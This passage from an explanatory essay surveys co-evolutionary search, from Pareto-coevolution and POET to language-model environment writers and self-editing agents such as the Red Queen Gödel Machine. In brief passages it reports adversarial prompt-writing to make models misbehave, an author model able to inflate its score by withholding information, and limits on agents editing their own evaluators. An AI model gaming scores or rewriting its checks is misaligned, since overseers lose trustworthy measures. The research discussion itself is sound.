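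Progress is still possible under this rule. A new candidate D that draws with A, beats B and draws with C would dominate A and replace it. D would not dominate B or C, because B does better against C and C does better against A.

Liskowski and Krawiec add that results should be kept separate because a good solution often has to master several unrelated skills, which an average ignores. But most pairs of candidates may then be incomparable. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which more than 75% of the candidates explored were not dominated by any other, so keeping every non-dominated candidate gives the search little direction.

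Keeping an archive of old opponents is another way to stop the cycle. Suppose the search begins with B and accepts a new champion only if it beats every earlier one. A beats B and becomes champion. C beats A but loses to B, so the rule rejects it. If the search had begun with A, the same rule would have accepted C and then rejected B. The archive prevents the cycle, but the final champion depends on where the search began and is no better than the other two.

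### Which tests are enough

Pareto dominance is only as reliable as the tests used to establish it. If C were missing from the opponents in the table, A would appear to dominate B, because B does better than A only against C. De Jong and Pollack (2003), in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, asked how many tests a search needs to avoid such mistakes.

They assume that each candidate has underlying objectives, such as separate skills, that the search cannot measure directly. An ideal evaluation would rank one candidate above another whenever the first dominated the second on those objectives. The search has access only to the results of tests, where a test can be an opponent or a test case.

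De Jong and Pollack call a set of tests complete for a given group of candidates if, whenever one candidate does better than another on any possible test, it also does better than that other candidate on at least one test in the set. In the table, B does better than A only against opponent C, C does better than B only against A, and A does better than C only against B. A complete set for these three candidates must therefore include all three opponents.

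Their theorem states that Pareto dominance over a complete set of tests gives exactly the same preferences as dominance over the hidden objectives. It rests on an assumption that they call the interaction requirement:

a is higher than b on some underlying objective ⇔ some possible test gives a a better result than b

The double arrow means that each statement implies the other, so every real advantage must show up in some possible test, and any advantage a test shows must be real.

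To prove this, suppose a dominates b on the complete set, but b is higher than a on some hidden objective. The requirement means that some possible test gives b a better result than a, and completeness means that the set contains such a test. But a does at least as well as b on every test in the set, which is a contradiction. So a is at least as high as b on every hidden objective. It is also strictly higher on at least one, because it got a better result on at least one test. The other direction works the same way.

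A complete set can also be small. For n candidates, there are fewer than n² ordered pairs, and one test per pair is enough. A group of 50 candidates therefore never needs more than 2,500 tests, however many are possible. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find these tests. De Jong and Pollack guarantee success only in the limit, for a search that could generate any possible test and that keeps every test that reveals a new difference. A complete set may also become incomplete when the candidates change.

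The interaction requirement is the most demanding part. In Hillis's experiment, the tests could reveal any sorting error but not an unnecessary comparator, so no set of test lists would recover shortness if it counted as one of the underlying objectives. The theorem also provides no way to weigh one objective against another, so it gives no basis for choosing between two candidates with different strengths.

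De Jong and Pollack turned the idea into an algorithm called DELPHI. Hillis's parasites scored by defeating networks, but a test in DELPHI scores by telling candidates apart, so a test that every candidate fails scores nothing. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it dominates the old one on the current tests. A new test can replace only its own parent, and only if it reveals every difference between candidates that the parent reveals and at least one more.

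De Jong and Pollack tried DELPHI on variants of the number games. In the hardest one, each candidate was a list of five numbers, and each test checked only one of them. Progress was difficult because 86% of mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. They tracked the lowest of the five numbers, which can keep rising only if all five improve. DELPHI made steady progress by this measure over 100 runs. Methods that did not require each new test to dominate its parent produced specialised candidates that improved on some numbers but not the rest.

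These games satisfy the interaction requirement by design, so the results show that the algorithm can find good tests when good tests exist. De Jong later developed a related method in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*. It accepts any detectable improvement and never gets worse by its own measure, which covers only the tests the search has found.

### Comparing champions with their ancestors

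Researchers can also look for progress after a run has finished. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed pitting current individuals against ancestral opponents. In a search with predators and prey, researchers would save the best predator and the best prey from each generation, then let each saved predator chase the saved prey of all earlier generations. If the populations are in an arms race, late predators should catch early prey easily, but if they are cycling through the same strategies, a predator might catch the prey of 10 generations ago and lose to the prey of 20 generations ago.

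Bader-Natal and Pollack point out in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that two predator-prey results are comparable only if they involve the same predator or the same prey. They also criticise saving only champions, which leaves out the rest of the population.

Miconi argues that much of the confusion about progress comes from using one word for three things. Local progress means new individuals do better than their ancestors against current opponents, historical progress means they do better against all opponents met so far, and global progress means they do better against all possible opponents. Natural selection directly produces only local progress. An archive can enforce historical progress, and Cliff and Miller's comparison can detect it. People usually want global progress, but they can't measure it directly unless they can test every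 possible opponent.

Historical and global progress can conflict. Miconi describes an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved predators and prey with and without a "Hall of Fame", an archive of past champions that every newcomer had to face. With the archive, individuals became better at defeating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to individuals evolved without it. Miconi suggests that permanent opponents make the challenges less diverse. Each new champion is also a smaller fraction of the growing archive, so the test becomes almost as rigid as a fixed fitness function.

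Sevan Ficici looked for conditions under which historical progress would guarantee global progress. Miconi explains that the average score gives no such guarantee, because a candidate with the best average against every opponent so far may still be worse than its predecessor against the full set of possible opponents. A Nash equilibrium does give the guarantee. It is a strategy, often a random mixture of simpler ones, against which no alternative scores better than the strategy itself does. In the table above, playing A, B and C a third of the time each is a Nash equilibrium, because every reply to it averages ½. The guarantee holds only if the search keeps every opponent and compares candidates against all of them, which soon takes too much computation.

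Miconi proposes a more practical check, cross-validation, in which champions from one run face opponents from another. A win then shows that a champion can beat more than its own ancestors, though the outside opponents are still only a sample of those possible.

### Digital Red Queen

Language models have brought competitive co-evolution back into wide use. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which one model writes prompts designed to make another misbehave, while the other learns to refuse them. The old problems have returned, along with some of the old remedies. Some attackers settle on a few types of attack, so one system forces its attacker to find others by blocking attacks that have already worked. Another replays past failures so that the defender does not forget them. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, likewise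 trained its main players against past versions and against "exploiters" that targeted their weaknesses.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied these dynamics in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs called warriors, which run in the same simulated computer memory and try to make each other crash. Memory does not separate instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or its own. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

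The procedure starts with one warrior. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to do well in battles against all the previous champions. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warrior programs and modifies existing ones. The search within a round uses MAP-Elites, and its axes are the number of parallel processes a warrior starts and the amount of memory it uses. At the end of the round, the best warrior joins the list of champions and is never changed after that.

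The fitness function rewards both surviving and eliminating others. A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and the warriors still alive at each moment share that moment's points. In a battle between two warriors, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one destroys the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but each evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average. Each search had mostly found a specialist suited to its own target.

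They then ran the full procedure 96 times, each time starting from a different human warrior. They measured progress with one-on-one battles against 317 human warriors, and the results did not affect selection. A warrior's generality is the share of these opponents it beats or draws with. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the best warriors beat 80% of the human set outright. This is better evidence of global progress than victories over ancestors, because the opponents came from outside the search. However, they represent only the strategies that human players thought of.

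The experiment also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Facing the last ten instead of only the latest reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77%. Yet generality rose even when warriors faced only the latest champion, so a search can improve against outsiders even if its own champions cycle. Conversely, the Hall of Fame experiment showed that steady improvement against ancestors does not guarantee improvement against outsiders.

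As the rounds went on, warriors from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by each warrior's list of scores against the 317 human warriors. But the variation in source code between runs stayed about the same, as measured using lists of numbers that a separate model produced from the code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which different species develop similar traits, such as eyes, through different genetic mechanisms.

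The trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues pooled many runs. Part of it may come from how they measured behaviour. Two warriors that beat almost every opponent will have similar lists of scores even if they win by different methods, so rising generality alone could make the lists more alike. Behaviour also changed less from round to round as a run went on, which they partly expected because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents that the next warrior must face.

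## Environments generated alongside the agents that must solve them

In Core War, new opponents keep appearing but the simulated memory and its rules stay the same. A search can also change the environment itself, producing new mazes, obstacle courses or programming tasks as agents learn to solve the old ones. This can produce impossible environments, a problem that evenly matched games mostly avoid. A maze designer can always defeat an agent by walling off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze, so any such method needs a way to tell hard environments from impossible ones.

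### Mazes and solvers that only have to meet a threshold

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The method does not rank those that pass, so a network that solves ten mazes has no advantage over a network that solves one. Brant and Stanley took the idea from nature, where an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce.

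Under this rule, an unsolvable maze leaves no descendants. Mazes can still become harder, because a mutation that adds a wall survives as long as one network can solve the maze. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that solved them, without a behaviour descriptor or an archive of past novelties.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* identifies two weaknesses. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing rewards it for finding a better route. The rule also deletes any maze that no current network can solve immediately, even if one could master it after a little training. Mazes therefore become more complex only by drift, when random changes happen to make a maze harder but a current network can still solve it.

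Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that a simulated world stagnated when the minimal criterion was extremely strict or completely relaxed. The population diversified steadily only at levels in between.

### How POET produces courses and walkers

POET also uses a threshold, but it trains each walker on its own course, so it can accept a course that no walker can solve yet. It starts with flat ground and a walker with random weights, then repeats three operations.

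POET creates new courses by mutating old ones. A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A course can become a parent once its walker scores 200. The first mutation that introduces gaps allows widths from 0 to 0.8, and later ones move the limits of that range by 0.4 at a time. POET generates up to 512 child courses and keeps those on which the parent's walker scores between 50 and 300. It then gives priority to the ones least like the courses it already has. When the list of active courses is full (at 20, in the main experiments), the oldest one drops out.

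In POET, every walker trains on its own course between rounds of mutation. POET also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, both as they are and after one training step. If a newcomer outscores a course's current walker, a copy of the newcomer replaces it.

The kneeling walker that learned to stand on another course was one of many successful transfers. Each of three runs made about 19,000 attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course, and roughly half succeeded. In three repeat runs without transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. With transfers, it solved such courses in every run.

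POET's designers also compared it with an ordinary curriculum. They picked courses that POET had solved and, for each one, trained a new walker on a sequence of courses whose obstacles grew step by step towards that target, using as much computation as POET had spent. The curriculum often reached the easiest targets but fell well short of the harder ones, which is good evidence that indirect routes can matter. However, POET had already solved all the targets, so the comparison does not show how it would do on a course someone else had chosen. Its designers acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching such a course.

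### Enhanced POET's two measures

POET judged whether a course was new by comparing its obstacle numbers with those of other courses. Someone had to choose those numbers, and they would mean nothing in a different kind of environment. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a measure based on how existing agents perform. If agents rank differently on a new course than on other courses, the new course probably requires something different of them.

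To compute the measure, the system runs every active and archived agent on the course. It limits extreme scores, since a very low score means the agent failed and a very high one means it has nothing left to learn. It then replaces the scores with evenly spaced ranks, from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. The invented example below has three walkers. Walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

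| Course | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Description of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 260 | 150 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| Gentle bumps | 240 | 200 | 90 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| High stumps | 110 | 70 | 220 | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |

Gentle bumps lower every score but leave the order unchanged, so the distance between flat ground and gentle bumps is 0. The distance between flat ground and high stumps is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search.

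The measure can be computed without knowledge of stumps or gaps, but it detects only differences that change how the existing agents rank. If all the walkers had the same gait, they might rank the same on a course that required a new gait as they do on flat ground. On the original obstacle courses, the measure also took about 82% more training computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same diversity and difficulty.

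In Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues could use courses that a short list of obstacle types couldn't describe. A small neural network generates each landscape by computing the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscapes can become steadily more intricate.

The other measure, ANNECS ("accumulated number of novel environments created and solved"), tracks progress over a whole run. An environment counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, and if the system eventually solves it. Generating many easy variations or impossible courses therefore would not raise the count.

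Wang and colleagues ran the original POET and Enhanced POET five times each. The original kept pace at first, but its count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still adding environments at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because the harder courses took longer to solve. A 60,000-iteration run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The comparison changed both the algorithm and how courses were described. Wang and colleagues attribute the original POET's plateau to its small set of obstacle types, so the richer landscapes probably explain most of Enhanced POET's longer run. They also expect Enhanced POET to run out of new obstacle courses eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of landscapes.

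### Regret, and where it misleads

POET relies on score limits that people set by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a measure of suitable difficulty that would adjust itself. Their system, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. One designs mazes, and the other two, called the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer's reward is the regret:

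regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

The designer is rewarded only when the antagonist succeeds where the protagonist fails. It gets nothing for an impossible maze, where both agents score 0, or for a trivial one, where both do equally well. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. For example, if the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the protagonist fails both, the designer gets more reward for the short maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the designer has to move on to something harder.

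Strictly, regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, for which the antagonist is a stand-in. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the protagonist reaches an equilibrium with the designer and antagonist, who act together as a team, it will have minimised its largest possible regret. They note that this kind of training may not reach an equilibrium.

After training, the protagonists attempted mazes designed by people, which none of them had seen before. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained with a designer that aimed only to lower their reward solved the two mazes in 10% and 0% of trials. Agents trained on random layouts never solved either.

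Later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate is the best return the agent has achieved on an environment, or level, minus the return it predicts for itself. Prioritised Level Replay generates random levels and replays those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also mutates those levels, although *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that the mutations are still random.

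Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested what estimates of regret measure. They collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly across a trained agent's success rates, from never solved to always solved. The estimate based on the best past return rose slightly with the agent's success rate and did not pick out the levels it solved only sometimes. Another common estimate was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts its own returns poorly because it sees only part of its surroundings. In settings simple enough to compute true regret, choosing levels by true regret worked well.

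"No Regrets: Investigating and Improving Regret Approximations for Curriculum Discovery" proposed choosing training levels by learnability, a simpler score than estimates of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and highest, at 0.25, at a success rate of 50%. By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and draws half of each training batch from them. It did better than Prioritised Level Replay, ACCEL and purely random levels in all four test domains.

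Even when regret is computed exactly, maximizing it can stall learning. For example, a corridor may fork, with the goal at the left end in one level and at the right end in another, and the agent cannot see which. The best agent for each level goes straight to the goal, but an agent that has to handle both can only guess, so its regret is 0.5 on each and no training will reduce it. A designer that seeks the highest regret would keep presenting these two levels and ignore a third where the regret is 0.3 and training could remove it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally that learning can stagnate in this way and introduced an algorithm that continues to improve the agent on the remaining levels.

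*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists this problem among its reasons for preferring learnability. But learnability does not solve the fork example, where a guessing agent succeeds half the time and both levels get the maximum score of 0.25. As in the noisy-television problem, one measurement of success cannot distinguish a half-learned skill from a coin toss. Telling them apart requires checking whether the success rate rises with practice.

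### Language models as judges of interest and authors of environments

All these systems vary the settings of a simulator that people built, so none of them could turn an obstacle course into a cooking task. Language models loosened this limit because they can write a new environment as a program. In their 2026 survey, Zong and colleagues describe systems that match the difficulty of new tasks to an agent's success rate, turn its failed attempts into new tasks, or write each task together with a program that checks the answer.

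OMNI (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose tasks. An agent can make steady progress on endless minor variations of one task, such as collecting two, three and then four of the same object, so progress alone doesn't show that a task is worth training on. OMNI prompts the language model with the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which others would be interesting to learn. Training then favours tasks that are predicted to be interesting and on which the agent is making progress.

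Its successor OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also handles tasks that nobody listed in advance. A language model describes a new task in words and then writes the environment in Python, including the rewards and the test for success. A language model then compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, and the result informs later proposals.

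OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", takes its standard from people, but indirectly, through what one model learned from human writing and through the wording of the prompt. This standard is useful for excluding tasks that are new but pointless, which a distance formula cannot do. However, the model may also reject a task that would help a particular agent if nothing in human writing makes the task sound worthwhile. Enhanced POET's ranking measure avoids this bias because it depends on the system's own agents, but it does not account for what people would find useful.

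In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) criticise OMNI-EPIC for generating environments without also making the agents robust. In their system, a language model writes both the environments and the policies, which are programs that control an agent. They prompt it separately for environments on which the current policies do badly and for a policy that solves the newest environment. The tasks were grid mazes with keys and locked doors, navigation around obstacles, and simulated city driving.

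A policy written for the newest maze may fail on older ones. COvolve therefore keeps all its policies and picks one at random for each attempt, using the probabilities that give the best result on the worst environment:

choose p₁, p₂, … to maximise the smallest value, over all environments j, of p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + …

Here pᵢ is the probability of using policy i and mᵢⱼ is its success rate in environment j. Suppose the old policy always solves maze 1 and never solves maze 2, while the new one solves maze 1 half the time and maze 2 always. Using only the new policy gives a worst-case success rate of ½. Choosing the old policy a third of the time raises this to ⅔, the mixture's success rate in both mazes.

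In the driving and maze tasks, Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies on standard environments from outside the search. On three mazes, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time. In an unfamiliar town, the mixture succeeded on 71% of drives and the latest policy on 62%, but there were only two runs, so the gap could be due to chance. The mixture more clearly helped preserve performance on the environments from its own run.

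COvolve's environment writer generates environments meant to make policies fail. The same objective led PAIRED's predecessors to generate impossible mazes. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent impossible environments by restricting the writer to helper functions that guarantee a solution. People had to write those functions for each domain, so they still did part of the work of judging environments.

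### Environment Duels

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well language models write environments for one another. Nine leading models each wrote ten text-based games. In one, the player has to find the fault in an industrial cooling system with only a few tests and repair kits, and one of the temperature probes may be wrong. A player has 24 actions. The models also wrote a hint for each game, aiming for games that capable models would fail without the hint and pass with it.

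All nine models played every game, including their own, in four variants with and without the hint. Each model then received anonymous results and three pairs of complete playthroughs, and revised its game once. All nine models then played again, bringing the total to 12,960 episodes.

Jin and colleagues call the benefit of a hint its lift:

hint lift = pass rate with the hint − pass rate without it

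The revision lowered the average pass rate without hints from 84.9% to 78.5%. The pass rate with hints hardly changed (91.2% to 91.9%), so hint lift rose from 6.3 to 13.4 points. The authors had mostly added difficulty that their hints resolved, which is harder to do than making a game more obscure. A single revision can show that authors respond to feedback, but not whether the process would continue over many rounds.

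#### Why the best solvers were not the best authors

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most games, but three smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the hardest ones. These three wrote nine of the ten games that Claude Opus 5 failed at least once, so their games were hard even for a strong player. As game writers, the two best solvers ranked no higher than fourth for difficulty and seventh for hint lift.

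Jin and colleagues suggest that writing environments is a separate skill that depends on training. DeepSeek's developers report that agents helped train their model by building tasks and calibrating their difficulty. This fits DeepSeek's result, but Jin and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for the other two models.

The playthroughs explain the hint results more directly. Weaker authors tended to name the trap and the right move, while the strongest authors described the underlying mechanism and left the player to work out what to do, which suited players like themselves. Hints from the strongest group turned 17.7% of the weakest group's previously successful attempts into failures, compared with at most 7.7% for hints from other authors. The weaker models had been winning by exploring slowly, and they committed too early when given a hint they could not fully use.

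Another explanation from Jin and colleagues has little support. They propose that the strongest models learned less from feedback because they mostly watched weaker players who exposed few shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation, since it left its games almost unchanged, but across all nine models, solving ability had almost no correlation with how much harder the revised games were (0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1).

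The models' ideas also overlapped. Eight of the nine models used rules based on odd and even numbers, although the instructions never mentioned them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each wrote a cooling-system game with unreliable visible instruments. Adding language models to a search may therefore yield fewer new ideas than expected from their number.

#### How invalid games were found

Before a game entered the duel, the system ran a few test actions and the game's author reviewed it in a fresh session. Afterwards, Jin and colleagues flagged any variant that all nine models failed, either with or without the hint, and found three out of 360. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inspected the code and the playthroughs, and each found a winning sequence of actions for all three. Both models and a human reviewer still judged the three variants invalid, because one game hid the deadlines that players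 needed for planning and the other game's code did not follow its stated temperature rule. Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the results.

A game can therefore be winnable and still unfair. In the game with hidden deadlines, no model won without the hint and eight of nine won with it. That result is close to perfect under the duel's scoring, so an author could raise its score by withholding information instead of posing a better problem. The audit would miss such a game if even one model won by luck without the hint. The audit also kept the other variants of both faulty games, even though all variants of a game share code.

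#### What training on the games taught

Jin and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on games by four authors, using 200 new games from each and no hints. They tested each copy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, tool use and general reasoning. The table compares the average improvement with Qwen's hint lift on each author's games in the duel.

| Author of the training games | Qwen's earlier hint lift (points) | Average gain (points) |
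|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 0.1 |

DeepSeek wrote the hardest games in the duel, but Qwen learned almost nothing from them. It learned most from GPT-5.6 Sol's games, whose hints were among the least useful on average across all players but did help Qwen. The best predictor of training value was therefore how much a hint helped the learner being trained. This resembles PAIRED, which favors tasks just beyond an agent's current ability.

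The evidence is thin, though. There were only four authors, and each hint-lift figure comes from about 40 pairs of plays, so the gap between the top and bottom authors is about five plays. The gains are also small enough that repeating the training runs might change their order.

### Making tasks harder without watching the learner

Nearly all the methods so far use an agent's performance to decide which environments to make. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this signal becomes less useful as the agent improves, because the agent fails less often and its failures reflect only the situations it has already met. The paper's system trains agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It starts with 500 tasks and makes each one harder over 15 generations, without running the agent that will later train on them.

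Fan and colleagues define a task's difficulty by the steps needed to solve it:

difficulty = sum over all steps of [−log P(situation) − log P(skill, given the situation)]

The probabilities describe how common a situation or skill is in general, not how familiar it is to one model. A step adds log 40 to a task's difficulty if its situation occurs in one task in ten and calls for the step's skill one time in four. A task can therefore become harder if it needs more steps, involves a rarer situation, or requires a rarer skill. In each generation, AI agents plan and make one of these changes. The new task must pass a review against written quality criteria, its reference solution must work, and a solution that does nothing must fail.

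The pass rates of three strong models eventually fell to zero with the default size of change. Fan and colleagues therefore present the tasks in order during training and move on from a task once the agent solves it in at least seven of eight attempts. This training raised the scores of two Qwen models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points.

The two models' best scores were 71.5% and 64.9%, compared with 62.9% and 55.1% when a co-evolutionary method built new tasks from the agent's failures. Claude Opus 5 wrote the same number of training tasks in both cases. In Fan and colleagues' method, the agent's success rate still determined when harder tasks appeared. The agent's progress may matter more for the timing of tasks than for their content, but the experiment tested only one form of co-evolution, which analysed the agent's failures once every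 50 training steps.

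## Replacing evaluators at checkpoints against trusted labels or executable tests

Generated environments give agents new problems, but in most of the systems above the rule for judging success stays the same. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also replaces its evaluators as the search proceeds.

### Self-editing agents with fixed evaluators

The system's name also refers to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This theoretical program rewrites any part of its own code, including the utility function that measures its success, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Goedel Machines* explains that the program must first prove a new utility function useful according to the present one, so it can't simply switch to a function that promises bigger rewards.

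Proofs of this kind are rarely possible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses tests instead. The search starts with an archive containing one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, an agent from the archive analyses its own test results, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code. A coding benchmark then scores the new version, and the archive keeps every version that can still edit code. The language model never changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

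This method assumes that agents with high scores are good at improving themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing agents' scores with the best results among their descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks. Their system chooses which agent to modify by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants. For example, if an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its children pass 16 of 20, its pooled rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%, so it ranks above a childless agent that passes 6 of 10. Pooled rates had a correlation of 0.78 with later success. The system's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in less than half the computing time.

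Outside coding, getting better at a task does not necessarily make an agent better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent and a "meta-agent" that does the rewriting in one editable program, so that the search can improve both. The evolved paper reviewers predicted conference decisions with 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a hand-built reviewer. The meta-agent could not change how the system evaluated its work. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation but add that a fixed evaluation makes experiments safer and more stable.

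### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, each entry in the archive is a workspace, a shared body of code. It contains task agents such as a paper writer, evaluators such as a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent. The meta-agent can edit all of this code, including its own, but not the harness that runs the agents and records their scores.

At each step, the search either expands the archive or evaluates something already in it. To expand, it picks a workspace with a promising family record, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, and the meta-agent edits a copy. To evaluate, it runs one agent on one task and usually records a pass or a fail. In most experiments, the search expands only when N^0.6 is at least the number of workspaces in the archive, where N is the number of evaluations so far. After 1,000 evaluations, the archive would hold about 63 workspaces.

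As with the code reviewers described earlier, each evaluator stays frozen for an epoch while challengers compete to replace it. The meta-agent creates the challengers through its edits, and the search tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels.

| Work | Evaluator | Source of the anchor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Paper reviewer | Accept or reject decisions at machine-learning conferences |
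| Olympiad proofs | Proof grader | Grades from human experts |
| Code for Polyglot tasks | Code reviewer | Human decisions on proposed code changes |
| Code for DeepSWE tasks | Code reviewer | Whether each code change passed the benchmark's tests |

At a checkpoint, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the current evaluator if its score is strictly higher than the current evaluator's. In the basic version, the current evaluator's judgements don't affect the choice. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, adopts a new utility function only if the change is better according to the present one.

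Iacob and colleagues also divide their data into three parts. The meta-agent sees results on the training examples, agents and evaluators are selected on separate validation examples, and a third set is used only for the final measurement.

### A score that allows for small samples

Comparing raw accuracy on the anchor would favour lucky newcomers, because a challenger tested on only a few examples can easily get nearly all of them right. The system therefore uses a more cautious score, which it takes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine:

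score = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is, given the results so far. Its 5% quantile is a low estimate, with 95% of the probability above it. More results narrow the distribution, which brings this estimate closer to the observed accuracy.

Suppose the current evaluator has judged 40 of 50 anchor examples correctly and a challenger has judged 9 of 10 correctly. The challenger has higher raw accuracy, 90% against 80%, but a lower cautious score, about 0.64 against 0.69, so the current evaluator stays. If the challenger went on to get 45 of 50 right, its score would be about 0.8 and it would replace the current evaluator. The system ignores candidates with fewer than five results, and even five out of five scores only 0.61.

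### Why the system erases old scores

When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the archive still contains the old evaluator's scores. In the invented example below, the old evaluator was lenient and the new one is strict, which shows how mixing their scores can mislead the search.

| | Accepted by the old reviewer | Accepted by the new reviewer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 30 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 32 of 50 (64%) |
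| Writer B | not tested | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Writer B does better with the new reviewer, the only one that has judged both. The combined record still ranks writer A first, because most of A's results come from the lenient reviewer. The search would keep building on A until enough new results had diluted the old ones.

The system therefore deletes every score that depended on the outgoing evaluator, including scores for work that the evaluator had helped to generate or select. It then recalculates the family records. It keeps the papers and proofs, along with results from executable tests and the anchor. When the search returns to an old writer, the new reviewer can judge that writer's stored papers without needing new ones.

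In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe erasure as the most important step. As evidence, they compared the archive's ranking before and after each evaluator replacement, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. In a control run that kept the old scores, it never fell below 0.90, so the new evaluators hardly affected which agents the search favoured.

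This confirms that old scores can outweigh a new judge's, but it doesn't show that the new ranking was better. Deleting much of the evidence would change a ranking in any case. In a separate set of paper-writing runs, the final reviewer scored 95.0% on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, with margins of error of about 10 points. A run that never replaced its reviewer scored clearly lower, at 78.2%. By the end, that reviewer had saturated and accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers.

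### Why checkpoints become rarer

Replacing an evaluator may force the system to score its earlier work again. The checkpoints get further apart over time to limit this rescoring. With a ratio of ρ = 2, they come after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations, and so on.

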